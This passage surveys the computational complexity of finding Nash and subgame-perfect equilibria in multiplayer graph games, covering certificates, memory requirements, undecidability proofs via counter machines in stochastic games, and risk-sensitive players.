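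A credible punishment has to end, so that Player 2 can expect to return to the agreed play. Suppose Player 2 stays at $b$ for $k$ moves after each deviation, and Player 1 always leaves $a$ immediately. Each round then has $k$ stays at $b$ and two moves between the vertices, so Player 1's average is

$$\frac{k+4}{k+2} = 1 + \frac{2}{k+2}.$$

This is above 1 for every $k$, and about 1.17 for $k = 10$. A finite-memory machine can only count up to some fixed $k$ or stay at $b$ forever, so no subgame-perfect equilibrium with finite memory gives Player 1 exactly 1.

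With infinite memory, Player 2 can punish each new deviation for longer than the last, for example for $n^2$ moves if $n$ moves have been played so far. If Player 1 keeps deviating, the average tends to 1. Each punishment is still finite, so at every point Player 2 expects to return to the agreed play and get 1. Player 1 punishes Player 2's deviations in the same way by staying at $a$. The agreed play is therefore the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but every such equilibrium uses infinite memory.

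### Short certificates

A certificate for constrained existence now has to show that a requirement $\lambda$ is a fixed point and that some $\lambda$-consistent play meets the bounds. Any fixed point will do, because a play consistent with it is also consistent with the least fixed point.

To verify that the update does not raise $\lambda(v)$ at a vertex $v$ of player $i$, we can use a game between Prover, who plays for the punishers, and Challenger, who plays for $i$:

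1. Prover proposes a $\lambda$-consistent play from the current vertex.
2. Challenger accepts it, or leaves it at one of $i$'s vertices by a different edge.
3. If Challenger leaves, Prover makes a new proposal from the vertex that the token has reached.

Challenger gets $i$'s payoff in the resulting play, and Prover tries to minimize it. The value of the game is $\mathrm{nego}(\lambda)(v)$, so a Prover strategy that keeps Challenger's payoff at or below $\lambda(v)$ proves that $\mathrm{nego}(\lambda)(v) \le \lambda(v)$. We still need to know whether Prover has such a strategy with a short description.

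In parity games, Prover can always propose the same lasso from the same vertex. In an arena with $n$ vertices, the lasso needs a path of at most $n^3 + n^2$ positions and a cycle of at most $n^2$. Such a lasso can replace any play without changing who wins or giving Challenger new opportunities to leave. The certificate contains one bit per vertex for $\lambda$, one lasso for the outcome, and, for each starting vertex, a list with one lasso per vertex. For $n = 10$, this is at most 101 lassos with at most 1,200 positions each. Once the verifier fixes the lassos, only Challenger has choices left, and the verifier can search the remaining graph for a winning path in polynomial time. The lassos also describe an equilibrium that a machine with polynomially many states can play, so parity games do not need infinite memory here.

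This places the problem in NP. Erich Grädel and Michael Ummels had already proved it NP-hard, so it is NP-complete, even for co-Büchi objectives. An algorithm can also compute $\lambda^*$ directly, since each vertex's requirement can rise only once, from losing to winning. Brice's thesis gives a running time of $2^{2^{O(pm)}} n^{12}$ for $p$ players and $m$ priorities, which is polynomial if $p$ and $m$ are fixed. For Büchi objectives, constrained existence is in P for Nash equilibria, but the thesis leaves open whether it is in P for subgame-perfect equilibria.

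In mean-payoff games, repeating the update may never reach the fixed point. In an example from the thesis, Player 1 owns vertex $a$, Player 2 owns vertex $b$, and alternating between them gives both players an average of 2. Player 2 can also leave $b$ for a region where a third player, whose payoff is always 0, can mix two cycles in any proportion. One cycle gives Players 1 and 2 payoffs of $(1,0)$, and the other gives them $(2,2)$. Player 1 can leave $a$ for a similar region with the rewards of Players 1 and 2 swapped.

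Each player's coalition value is 1. To punish Player 1, Player 2 leaves $b$, and the third player spends a proportion $x$ of the time on the first cycle. Player 2 then gets $2(1-x)$, which must be at least $\lambda_k(b)$, and Player 1 gets $2 - x$. The harshest acceptable punishment therefore gives

$$\lambda_{k+1}(a) = 1 + \frac{\lambda_k(b)}{2}.$$

The game is symmetric, so the requirements at both vertices are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2 but never reaching it.

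A certificate can simply state that the fixed point is 2. In general, the numbers in the least fixed point have only polynomially many digits. The requirements that an update does not raise form a union of polyhedra, each defined by short linear inequalities. The least fixed point comes from a corner of one of these polyhedra, and these corners have short coordinates.

Prover may need infinite memory in mean-payoff games, as in the game with the ever longer stays. But the proposals can all have the same form: a fixed path, then a fixed cycle repeated some number of times, then a fixed continuation. Only the number of repetitions grows, with the square of the elapsed time, so the certificate does not have to list it. For each starting vertex, one such pattern per vertex is enough. The certificate describes the outcome itself by proportions of cycles, as for Nash equilibria.

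Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard showed in 2021 that constrained existence of subgame-perfect equilibria in mean-payoff games is decidable. Their 2022 paper, *The Complexity of SPEs in Mean-payoff Games*, uses these certificates to prove that the problem is NP-complete. The same bound holds for $\varepsilon$-subgame-perfect equilibria. For weak subgame-perfect equilibria, Brice's 2026 paper proves NP-completeness with a similar certificate, which is simpler because the verifier only needs one consistent play for each edge. Brice's thesis leaves open whether constrained existence of subgame-perfect equilibria in mean-payoff games is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of players, meaning solvable in polynomial time for each fixed number of players, with an exponent that does not grow with that number.

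### Why reachability games become harder

In parity and mean-payoff games, one requirement per vertex is enough because payoffs do not depend on any finite prefix of the play. In a reachability game, a player who has reached a target has already won and is indifferent to the rest of the play. The threats available to a player therefore depend on which players have already won, and the number of possible sets of winners is exponential in the number of players.

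*On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* (2019) proves that constrained existence for subgame-perfect equilibria is PSPACE-complete in these games. The hardness proof reduces from deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. An example of such a formula is "there is an $x$ such that for every $y$, the clauses $(x \vee y)$ and $(\neg x \vee \neg y)$ both hold", which is false because one clause fails whenever $y$ has the same value as $x$.

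A reduction of this kind uses a player E for the existential variables, a player A for the universal variables, and one player for each clause. E and A choose values in the order the variables are quantified, and each choice moves the token to a vertex for the chosen literal. That vertex is a target for every clause player whose clause contains the literal. The token then passes the clause players one by one, and each can end the game by moving to a final vertex that is a target for that player and for A. If none of them does, the token reaches E's target.

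A clause player whose clause is true has already won and is willing to let the token pass. A player whose clause is false wins only by stopping the game, so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium this player stops it if the token arrives. If the formula is false, A can always make some clause false and win, so E cannot win in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the formula is true, E can make every clause true, and there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which E wins and all the satisfied clause players let the token pass.

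The reduction fails for Nash equilibria. In the example, E can choose $x$ true and A can choose $y$ false. Both clauses then hold and E wins. A could make the second clause false by choosing $y$ true, but that clause's player can threaten to let the token pass anyway. This threat deters A even though the clause's player would lose by carrying it out. For Nash equilibria, it is therefore enough that some assignment satisfies the formula, and checking this is in NP.

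The problem is still PSPACE-complete if players want to reach their targets as early as possible, as Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues (2019) prove in *The Complexity of Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Quantitative Reachability Games*. Their polynomial-space algorithm also tightens constraints until they stop changing. These games always have a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and according to Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues (2015), in *Weak Subgame Perfect Equilibria and their Application to Quantitative Reachability*, an algorithm can compute one that uses finite memory.

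### Discounted sums and energy

In discounted-sum games, weak and ordinary subgame-perfect equilibria are the same. If a player can gain by deviating infinitely often, they can also gain by deviating only finitely many times, because rewards far enough in the future barely change the total. The weak negotiation function therefore also describes the subgame-perfect outcomes of these games.

For the same reason, an algorithm can confirm whenever the answer to constrained existence is no. Two plays that agree on their first $n$ moves have discounted sums that differ by at most a constant times $\beta^n$. If a profile misses the bounds or allows a profitable deviation after some history, finitely many of its moves are therefore enough to prove this. The algorithm builds all profiles move by move and drops each one as soon as its moves so far rule it out. The algorithm eventually drops every profile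 and stops if no suitable equilibrium exists, and runs forever otherwise.

Brice's thesis shows that constrained existence for subgame-perfect equilibria in discounted-sum games is at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem, which is open. The same is true for Nash equilibria. In energy games, constrained existence is undecidable for both kinds of equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium in an energy game has the same payoffs as some finite-memory one, so an algorithm can confirm every yes answer by trying all finite-state machines. Whether an algorithm can also confirm every yes answer for subgame-perfect equilibria is open.

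| Objectives | Constrained existence, Nash | Constrained existence, subgame-perfect | Does a subgame-perfect equilibrium always exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | P | in NP | yes |
| Co-Büchi, parity | NP-complete | NP-complete | yes |
| Reachability | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | yes |
| Mean payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete | no |
| Discounted sum | open | open | yes |
| Energy | undecidable | undecidable | yes |

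### Checking a given profile

To check whether a profile is subgame-perfect, we must look for profitable deviations after every history, including those that the profile never produces. If one shared machine plays the whole profile and the objectives ignore finite beginnings, two histories that end at the same vertex with the machine in the same state lead to the same subgame, so we only need to check finitely many cases. We build the product of the arena and the machine, find every vertex-state pair that the token can reach when all players move freely, and run the Nash check from each.

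There are at most $|V| \cdot |M|$ pairs of a vertex and a memory state, and each check takes polynomial time for parity and mean-payoff objectives, so the whole check does too. In the market game, the profile with the price war is positional, so the pairs are the vertices. The profile passes the check from $a$ but fails it from $b$. Checking for a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium only requires trying each alternative edge once at each pair, with everyone following the machine afterwards.

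In reachability games, the check has to leave out players who have already won. For each player $i$, we delete $i$'s targets from the product to find the pairs that the token can reach before $i$ wins. We then put the targets back and check, for each of these pairs, whether $i$ loses from there under the profile but could win by deviating. This also takes polynomial time.

If each player has a separate machine, checking subgame-perfection is PSPACE-complete, as checking Nash equilibria is. An algorithm can guess a history move by move, storing only the current vertex and memory states, and then run the polynomial-space Nash check from the position it reaches. The earlier hardness proof, in which a deviator spells a word and other players guard a row of gates, also works here. The guards lose on every play, so all their threats are credible, and the profile is subgame-perfect exactly when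 it is a Nash equilibrium.

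## What changes when the game or the strategies involve chance?

In games with chance, whether the constrained existence problem is decidable can depend on how much memory the players may use. The problem is NP-complete if the players must use positional strategies and undecidable if they may use any strategy. It stays undecidable even if the bounds only require one chosen player to win with probability 1.

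An arena can contain chance vertices, which belong to no player and where the token moves at random with fixed probabilities. Players can also randomise their own moves. In either case, a profile no longer has a single outcome, and each player cares about their expected payoff, which for a win-or-lose objective is the probability of winning. A pure strategy never randomises, so a positional strategy is both pure and stationary.

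Ummels and Wojtczak call a turn-based game with chance vertices a stochastic multiplayer game. Most of their hardness results already hold for the simplest such games, in which each player wins if the token reaches one of that player's target terminal vertices. A terminal vertex can also have a fractional payoff such as 1/3, because a chance vertex that leads to a win with probability 1/3 has the same effect.

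If the objectives don't depend on any finite beginning of the play, these games always have a pure Nash equilibrium. An earlier proof by Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues assumed that any profile of optimal strategies becomes an equilibrium once punishments are added. Ummels and Wojtczak found a counterexample in which Player 0 can either end the game at once, so that both players lose, or pass the token to Player 1. If Player 0 passes, Player 0 wins for certain and Player 1 chooses whether to win too. Player 1 can't guarantee anything from the start, because Player 0 might end the game, so even a strategy of choosing to lose is optimal. But when Player 0 passes, Player 1 would do better by choosing to win, and no punishment can follow that move, so the profile is not an equilibrium. The corrected proof uses strategies that remain optimal after every history.

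### Forcing a player to toss a fair coin

In the six-vertex game from an earlier section, Player 3 needs memory, and randomising is no substitute. In other games, a player needs to randomise, and memory is no substitute. For example, suppose Player 1 and then Player 2 can leave the game. If either leaves, both get 1/2 and Player 0 loses. If both stay, Player 0 always wins and chooses which of the other two also wins.

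No pure equilibrium lets Player 0 win, however much memory the players have, because either Player 1 or Player 2 would get 0 and prefer to leave for 1/2. If Player 0 instead lets Player 1 win with probability $x$ and Player 2 win otherwise, Player 1 stays only if $x \ge 1/2$ and Player 2 stays only if $1 - x \ge 1/2$. Both stay only if $x = 1/2$, so Player 0 must toss a fair coin to win.

Two players with the option to leave can force a third to use one exact probability. The undecidability proof repeats this with a new probability each time.

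### Storing a counter in a probability

The proof starts from counter machines, which are programs with finitely many states and two counters that hold non-negative integers. At each step, the machine adds 1 to a counter, or checks whether a counter is 0 and subtracts 1 if it is not. Such machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide whether a given machine runs forever. Ummels and Wojtczak turn each machine into a game that has an equilibrium in which Player 0 wins with probability 1 if and only if the machine runs forever.

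The game simulates the machine step by step. Each step has three stages:

1. Two inspectors for each counter, A and B, can quit. Quitting pays A 1/3 and B 1/6, and Player 0 loses.
2. If nobody quits, the token moves to a test of counter 1 with probability 1/4, to a test of counter 2 with probability 1/4, and otherwise onwards.
3. Player 1 chooses the machine's next instruction. There is a real choice only when the machine checks whether a counter is 0.

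One team of four inspectors works on even steps and another on odd steps, so the game has ten players.

In a test, Player 0 can move to a marked vertex or toss a coin. Heads brings the token back to the same choice, and tails ends the game. Player 0 wins however the test ends. If Player 0 plans to toss the coin $i$ times and then move to the marked vertex, the token reaches that vertex with probability $2^{-i}$. We write $c_n$ for this probability in step $n$, and it represents the counter value $i$.

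Let A and B be the inspectors who work on step $n$ of one counter. Whenever a test of this counter ends the play, exactly one of them wins. From step $n$, the play ends in such a test with probability $\frac14 + \frac18 + \frac1{16} + \dots = \frac12$, so A's and B's winning probabilities $a_n$ and $b_n$ add up to 1/2. If Player 0 wins with probability 1, nobody quits, so $a_n \ge 1/3$ and $b_n \ge 1/6$. These bounds add up to 1/2, so $a_n = 1/3$.

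The winners at the ends are such that

$$a_n = \tfrac14\Big(1 - \tfrac{c_n}{4}\Big) + \tfrac{w}{8}\, c_{n+1} + \tfrac14\, a_{n+2},$$

where $w$ is 1 if the machine adds 1 to the counter between the two steps, 1/2 if it leaves the counter alone and 1/4 if it subtracts 1. The three terms cover the test in step $n$, the test in step $n+1$, and everything later. Since $a_n$ and $a_{n+2}$ are both 1/3, the equation gives

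$$c_{n+1} = \frac{c_n}{2w}.$$

Adding 1 to the counter therefore halves $c_n$, and subtracting 1 doubles it.

Suppose the counter is at 0 and the machine adds 1. If Player 0 leaves the counter at 0 and updates it correctly afterwards, A's expected payoff is 19/48 and B's is 5/48. B then quits, because quitting gives B 8/48. If Player 0 adds 2, A's expected payoff is 29/96, and A quits because this is less than 1/3.

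Player 1 also has to choose the right instruction. If Player 1 declares that the counter is 0, the game sets $c_{n+1}$ to 1, and the inspectors stay only if $c_n$ was already 1. If Player 1 subtracts 1 from a counter at 0, the equation requires $c_{n+1} = 2$, which is impossible because $c_{n+1}$ is a probability.

If randomising is allowed, Player 0 can't also take Player 1's role, because a mixture of wrong instructions might still give the inspectors the right average. A separate Player 1 never mixes the two instructions, because declaring 0 gives Player 1 a payoff of at least 1/4 and subtracting gives at most 1/6. Pure strategies rule out such mixtures, so one player can take both roles and nine players are enough.

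If the machine runs forever, Player 0 can update the counters correctly, and each inspector gets exactly what they would get by quitting. This gives a pure Nash equilibrium in which Player 0 wins with probability 1. If the machine stops, the simulation has no next step, and Player 0 loses with positive probability. So no algorithm can decide whether an equilibrium like this exists, or even confirm every case in which one does.

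*The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2009) proved undecidability for pure strategies and left the randomised case open. Ummels and Wojtczak's 2011 paper settled both cases. Brice notes that constrained existence is also undecidable for subgame-perfect equilibria.

### Where the memory enters

The arena is finite, so the token returns to the same few vertices each time a counter is tested, while the counter's value may keep growing. Player 0 has to remember the counter's current value and the number of coin tosses so far.

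A positional Player 0 always makes the same move at a test vertex. They either go to the marked vertex at once, which gives $c_n = 1$, or toss until tails comes up, which gives $c_n = 0$. A stationary Player 0 who goes to the marked vertex with probability $x$ each time gets

$$c_n = \frac{2x}{1+x},$$

which is again a single value for each test vertex. With $K$ memory states, there are at most $K$ values for each test vertex. Limited memory therefore can't simulate a machine whose counters grow without bound.

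When the game simulates a machine that adds 1 to a counter forever, the equilibrium needs infinitely many different probabilities. Ummels and Wojtczak add a player who can take a guaranteed win at the start and otherwise wins exactly when Player 0 does, so this player enters the simulation only if Player 0 will win with probability 1. The new game has a pure equilibrium in which Player 0 wins with probability 1, but no finite-memory equilibrium gives Player 0 any chance of winning.

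If the players may use any finite amount of memory, an algorithm can confirm yes answers by trying all memory machines, but the problem is still undecidable. Ummels and Wojtczak prove this by adding a third counter that goes up by 1 at every step of the simulated counter machine, and letting Player 0 win if the counter machine stops. If it stops, finite memory is enough for the simulation. If it runs forever, the third counter takes infinitely many values, and no finite-memory equilibrium lets Player 0 win with probability 1. The construction uses 14 players, or 13 for pure strategies. There is therefore no computable bound on the memory of these equilibria, since an algorithm could otherwise decide the problem by trying all memory machines up to the bound.

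If we fix the number of memory states in advance, the problem becomes decidable again. An algorithm can guess the memory machine, build it into the arena and look for a positional or stationary equilibrium there. This puts the problem in NP for pure strategies and in PSPACE for randomised ones.

### When every result is certain

Without chance, constrained existence is in NP for many objectives because a single play and the coalition values form a certificate. With chance vertices, adding punishments still turns a pure profile into an equilibrium if, after every history that can occur, each player's expected payoff is at least their coalition value. But that expected payoff can differ from one history to the next, and the simulation uses these differences to encode the counter values.

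This can't happen if the bounds require every player to win or lose with probability 1, because a player who wins with probability 1 still does so after every history that can occur, and the same goes for losing. The algorithm then only needs to delete every vertex from which some loser could win with positive probability against all the others. This leaves a one-player problem, in which the algorithm looks for parts of the arena where the token can stay forever so that the right players win, and checks whether the token can reach them with probability 1.

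Ummels and Wojtczak studied the problem of deciding whether a game with chance has a Nash equilibrium in which each player either wins or loses with probability 1. If such an equilibrium exists, there is also a pure one with finite memory. The problem is NP-complete for Streett objectives and PSPACE-complete for Muller objectives. They proved that it is in P for parity objectives with a fixed number of priorities. With any number of priorities, it is at most polynomially harder than solving parity games without chance.

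### Positional and stationary equilibria

A positional profile is a short certificate even with chance vertices. It turns the arena into a random process with fixed probabilities, and a verifier can compute each player's payoff and best deviation in polynomial time. The constrained existence problem for positional strategies is therefore in NP.

To prove it NP-hard, Ummels and Wojtczak use two players and an exact bound on one payoff. Player 0 marks each literal of a formula with $n$ variables as true or false, and Player 1 picks a literal from each clause. Chance leads to these choices with probabilities such that Player 1's payoff is

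$$\frac{a_1}{4} + \frac{a_2}{8} + \dots + \frac{a_n + p}{2^{n+1}},$$

where $a_i$ is how many of the literals $X_i$ and "not $X_i$" Player 0 marks as true. The number $p$ is always positive, and it is 1 only if every clause contains a literal marked as true. The payoff is exactly 1/2 only if every $a_i$ is 1 and $p$ is 1, so that Player 0's marks form a satisfying assignment.

The problem is also NP-hard for stationary strategies, but a stationary profile may be impossible to write down exactly. In another of Ummels and Wojtczak's games, Players 1 and 2 each own a vertex where they can leave for a payoff of 1/2, which makes Player 0 lose. If Player 1 stays, the game ends with probability $p$, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 1/2 and makes Player 3 win. Otherwise, Player 0 can end the game with a win for Player 1 or pass the token to Player 2. Play then continues in the same way with the roles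 of Players 1 and 2 swapped.

Player 3 benefits if Player 0 keeps passing the token, but Players 1 and 2 stay only if they expect at least 1/2. If Player 0 passes the token with probability $x$ each time, Player 1 stays only if

$$\frac{p/2 + (1-p)(1-x)}{1 - (1-p)^2x^2} \ge \frac12.$$

The largest such $x$ is $1/(1+\sqrt p)$, and Player 3 then wins with probability $\sqrt p$. For $p = 1/2$, Player 0 has to pass the token with probability $2 - \sqrt2 \approx 0.586$, which is irrational although every number in the game is rational.

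Ummels and Wojtczak combine copies of this game to reduce the square root sum problem to the stationary problem. The square root sum problem is to decide whether the square roots of given whole numbers add up to at least $k$. Researchers had asked since the 1970s whether this problem belongs to the polynomial hierarchy, which contains NP, coNP and $\Sigma_2^P$. Placing the stationary problem in NP would settle that question.

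Ummels and Wojtczak get a polynomial-space algorithm by writing the stationary problem as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the probability of each move, each player's expected payoff from each vertex, and an upper bound on what each player could get by deviating. The equations are not linear because they multiply unknown probabilities by unknown payoffs. The existential theory of the reals asks whether such a system has a solution in real numbers. The problems that reduce to it form the class $\exists\mathbb{R}$, which lies between NP and PSPACE.

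Kristoffer Arnsfelt Hansen and Steffan Sølvsten proved in 2020 that the stationary problem is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete (reported in Asadi, Chatterjee et al., *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games*, 2025).

### Approximating a stationary equilibrium

Players may not bother to deviate for a tiny gain, so an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium allows deviations that gain at most $\varepsilon$. Asadi and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a stationary $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium with payoffs within $\varepsilon$ of the bounds whenever an exact stationary equilibrium meets the bounds.

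The main difficulty is that the numbers can be very small. Polynomial equations can force doubly exponentially small values by repeated squaring. If $x_0 = 1/2$ and each $x_{k+1}$ is $x_k^2$, then $x_{30} = 2^{-2^{30}}$, which has more than a billion binary digits after the point. Asadi and colleagues construct a five-player game in which every stationary equilibrium that meets the bounds uses a doubly exponentially small probability. They also prove that probabilities never need to be smaller than this.

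A floating-point number solves the problem by storing a few leading digits and an exponent. An exponent of $2^{30}$ takes only 31 binary digits. Rounding in this form keeps the relative error in each probability small, which matters more than keeping the absolute error small. Suppose that at each visit to a vertex, the token leaves by one exit with probability $x$, leaves by another with probability $2x$, and otherwise stays. For any positive $x$, however small, the token eventually leaves by the first exit with probability $1/3$, but if we rounded $x$ to 0, it would stay forever.

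The algorithm guesses a strategy profile in floating-point form, then uses one NP query per player to check whether that player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. This places the search problem in $\mathrm{FNP^{NP}}$. FNP is the version of NP in which the algorithm must output the certificate, and the superscript means that the verifier can make NP queries. Asadi and colleagues show that the corresponding decision problem is NP-hard.

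### Players who cannot see everything

*Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games* (Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke, 2024) studies games in which the players may not see where the token is or what the others do. Before each move, every player receives a signal that may reveal some of this information. Finding a nearly optimal strategy is undecidable even for one player who wants to reach a target and always receives the same signal.

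If each player has a fixed number of memory states, the problem becomes decidable. For any fixed number of players, with the memory limits given in unary, an algorithm can decide in polynomial space whether a game with mean-payoff objectives has an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Finding an approximate one is in $\mathrm{FNP^{NP}}$, a result that also uses floating-point numbers. Players who deviate must respect the same memory limits, as in the second meaning of positional equilibrium given earlier.

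These games pose an NP-hard problem even for a single player without memory. In the reduction, chance picks a clause of a formula, and the player then gives each variable a value without knowing which clause was picked. The player wins if the values satisfy the clause. With ten clauses, the player can win with probability 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.9 if it is not.

### Randomising players in a deterministic arena

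Constrained existence in deterministic mean-payoff games is NP-complete for pure strategies, as an earlier section showed. Ummels and Wojtczak prove that it becomes undecidable when players may randomise. The problem remains undecidable even if only vertices that the token can never leave have non-zero rewards, a special case that is in P for pure strategies.

The proof simulates the same counter machines, but Player 0's own random choices replace the chance vertices. In a test, Player 0 goes to the marked vertex with probability $2^{-i}$ when the counter holds $i$. Player 0 no longer needs to count coin tosses but still has to remember $i$.

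Extra players make sure that Player 0 chooses fairly elsewhere. Suppose Player 0 continues the simulation with probability $p$ and otherwise moves to a test. Moving to a test pays one of the extra players 3 and another one 0, while continuing is worth 1 and 2 to them. They can quit for 2 and 1 respectively, so they stay only if

$$3(1-p) + p \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad 2p \ge 1,$$

which forces $p = 1/2$. The whole construction uses 14 players. With pure strategies, these games always produce a single play, so there are no probabilities in which to store a counter.

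The table compares these games with the stochastic games above. In the right-hand column, the players want to reach certain ends.

| Strategies | Deterministic arena, mean payoff | Arena with chance vertices |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Stationary | NP-hard, in PSPACE | $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete |
| Pure, any memory | NP-complete | undecidable |
| Randomised, any memory | undecidable | undecidable |

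If the players also move simultaneously, an equilibrium may not exist. One example can be pictured as a snowball fight in which Player 1 is hiding and Player 2 has a single snowball. In each round, Player 1 can run or keep hiding, and Player 2 can throw or wait. If Player 1 runs just as Player 2 throws, Player 1 loses. If only one of these happens, Player 1 wins, and if neither happens, they play another round. Player 1 gets $1$ for a win and $-1$ for a loss, Player 2 gets the opposite, and both get $0$ if the game never ends.

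Player 1 can get $1 - 2\varepsilon$ by running with probability $\varepsilon$ in each round, however small $\varepsilon$ is, so an equilibrium would have to give Player 1 exactly 1. But Player 2 can then do better, either by never throwing if Player 1 never runs, or by throwing in the first round in which Player 1 might run. Ummels and Wojtczak combine this game with their construction to show that, with simultaneous moves, it is undecidable whether any Nash equilibrium exists.

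### Players who care only about the worst or best case

Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025), in *Finding equilibria*, change what the players want instead of limiting their memory. A player might choose between a certain payoff of 1 and a lottery that pays 40 with probability 1/40. Both have an expected payoff of 1, but a cautious player may prefer the certain payoff. The entropic risk measure, a standard tool in finance, describes such attitudes with a parameter $\rho$. A player values a random payoff $X$ at

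$$-\frac{1}{\rho}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\rho X}\big].$$

The lottery is worth about 0.025 when $\rho = 1$ and about 36.3 when $\rho = -1$. As $\rho$ tends to 0, the measure approaches the expected payoff, so the constrained existence problem for players with any given attitudes to risk includes the undecidable problem above as a special case.

As $\rho$ tends to infinity, the player becomes an extreme pessimist, who cares only about the lowest payoff that has positive probability, and as $\rho$ tends to minus infinity, an extreme optimist, who cares only about the highest. Brice and colleagues prove that if every player is an extreme pessimist or an extreme optimist, and strategies can use unlimited memory, constrained existence is NP-complete. If all players are optimists, it is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P.

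Such players treat a payoff with probability 1/2 the same as one with probability 1/1,000, so the inspectors in the undecidability proof would no longer notice whether Player 0 had updated a counter correctly.

Memory still matters, however. Suppose two pessimists, Players 1 and 2, pass a token back and forth, and either can end the game instead. Whoever ends it gets 1 and the other gets 2, and both get 0 if the game never ends. No equilibrium gives both players a lowest possible payoff of 1. Each player would have to end the game with positive probability, so at least one would have to randomise. But that player could get 2 by always passing the token until the other ended the game, and the other player could not tell.

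If a chance vertex instead decides who gets the token first, both players see the result and can treat it as a shared coin flip. That player has to end the game, and if they pass the token on, the other player keeps returning it until they do. Each player's lowest payoff is then 1, and neither can raise it. The players need one bit of memory to know whose turn it is to end the game. No stationary equilibrium gives both players 1, because each would end the game with positive probability at every visit, and the other could wait for a payoff of 2.

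The general proof uses the same idea. A pessimist can't gain from a deviation as long as one play with positive probability still holds them to their current lowest payoff. The players therefore only need to remember whom the current play has to hold down in this way. When a random event splits the play, it divides this set of players among the branches, and whoever deviates faces punishment. Brice and colleagues show that any equilibrium with $n$ vertices and $p$ players has an equivalent one with at most

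$$3np - 2n + p + 1$$

memory states, which is 2,811 for 100 vertices and ten players. The equilibrium itself can therefore serve as the certificate. The problem is also NP-complete for pure, stationary and positional strategies, so restricting memory neither raises nor lowers its complexity here.

*Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (2026) extends the NP result to games with simultaneous moves in which play ends with probability 1. Here too, the equilibria need only polynomially many memory states.
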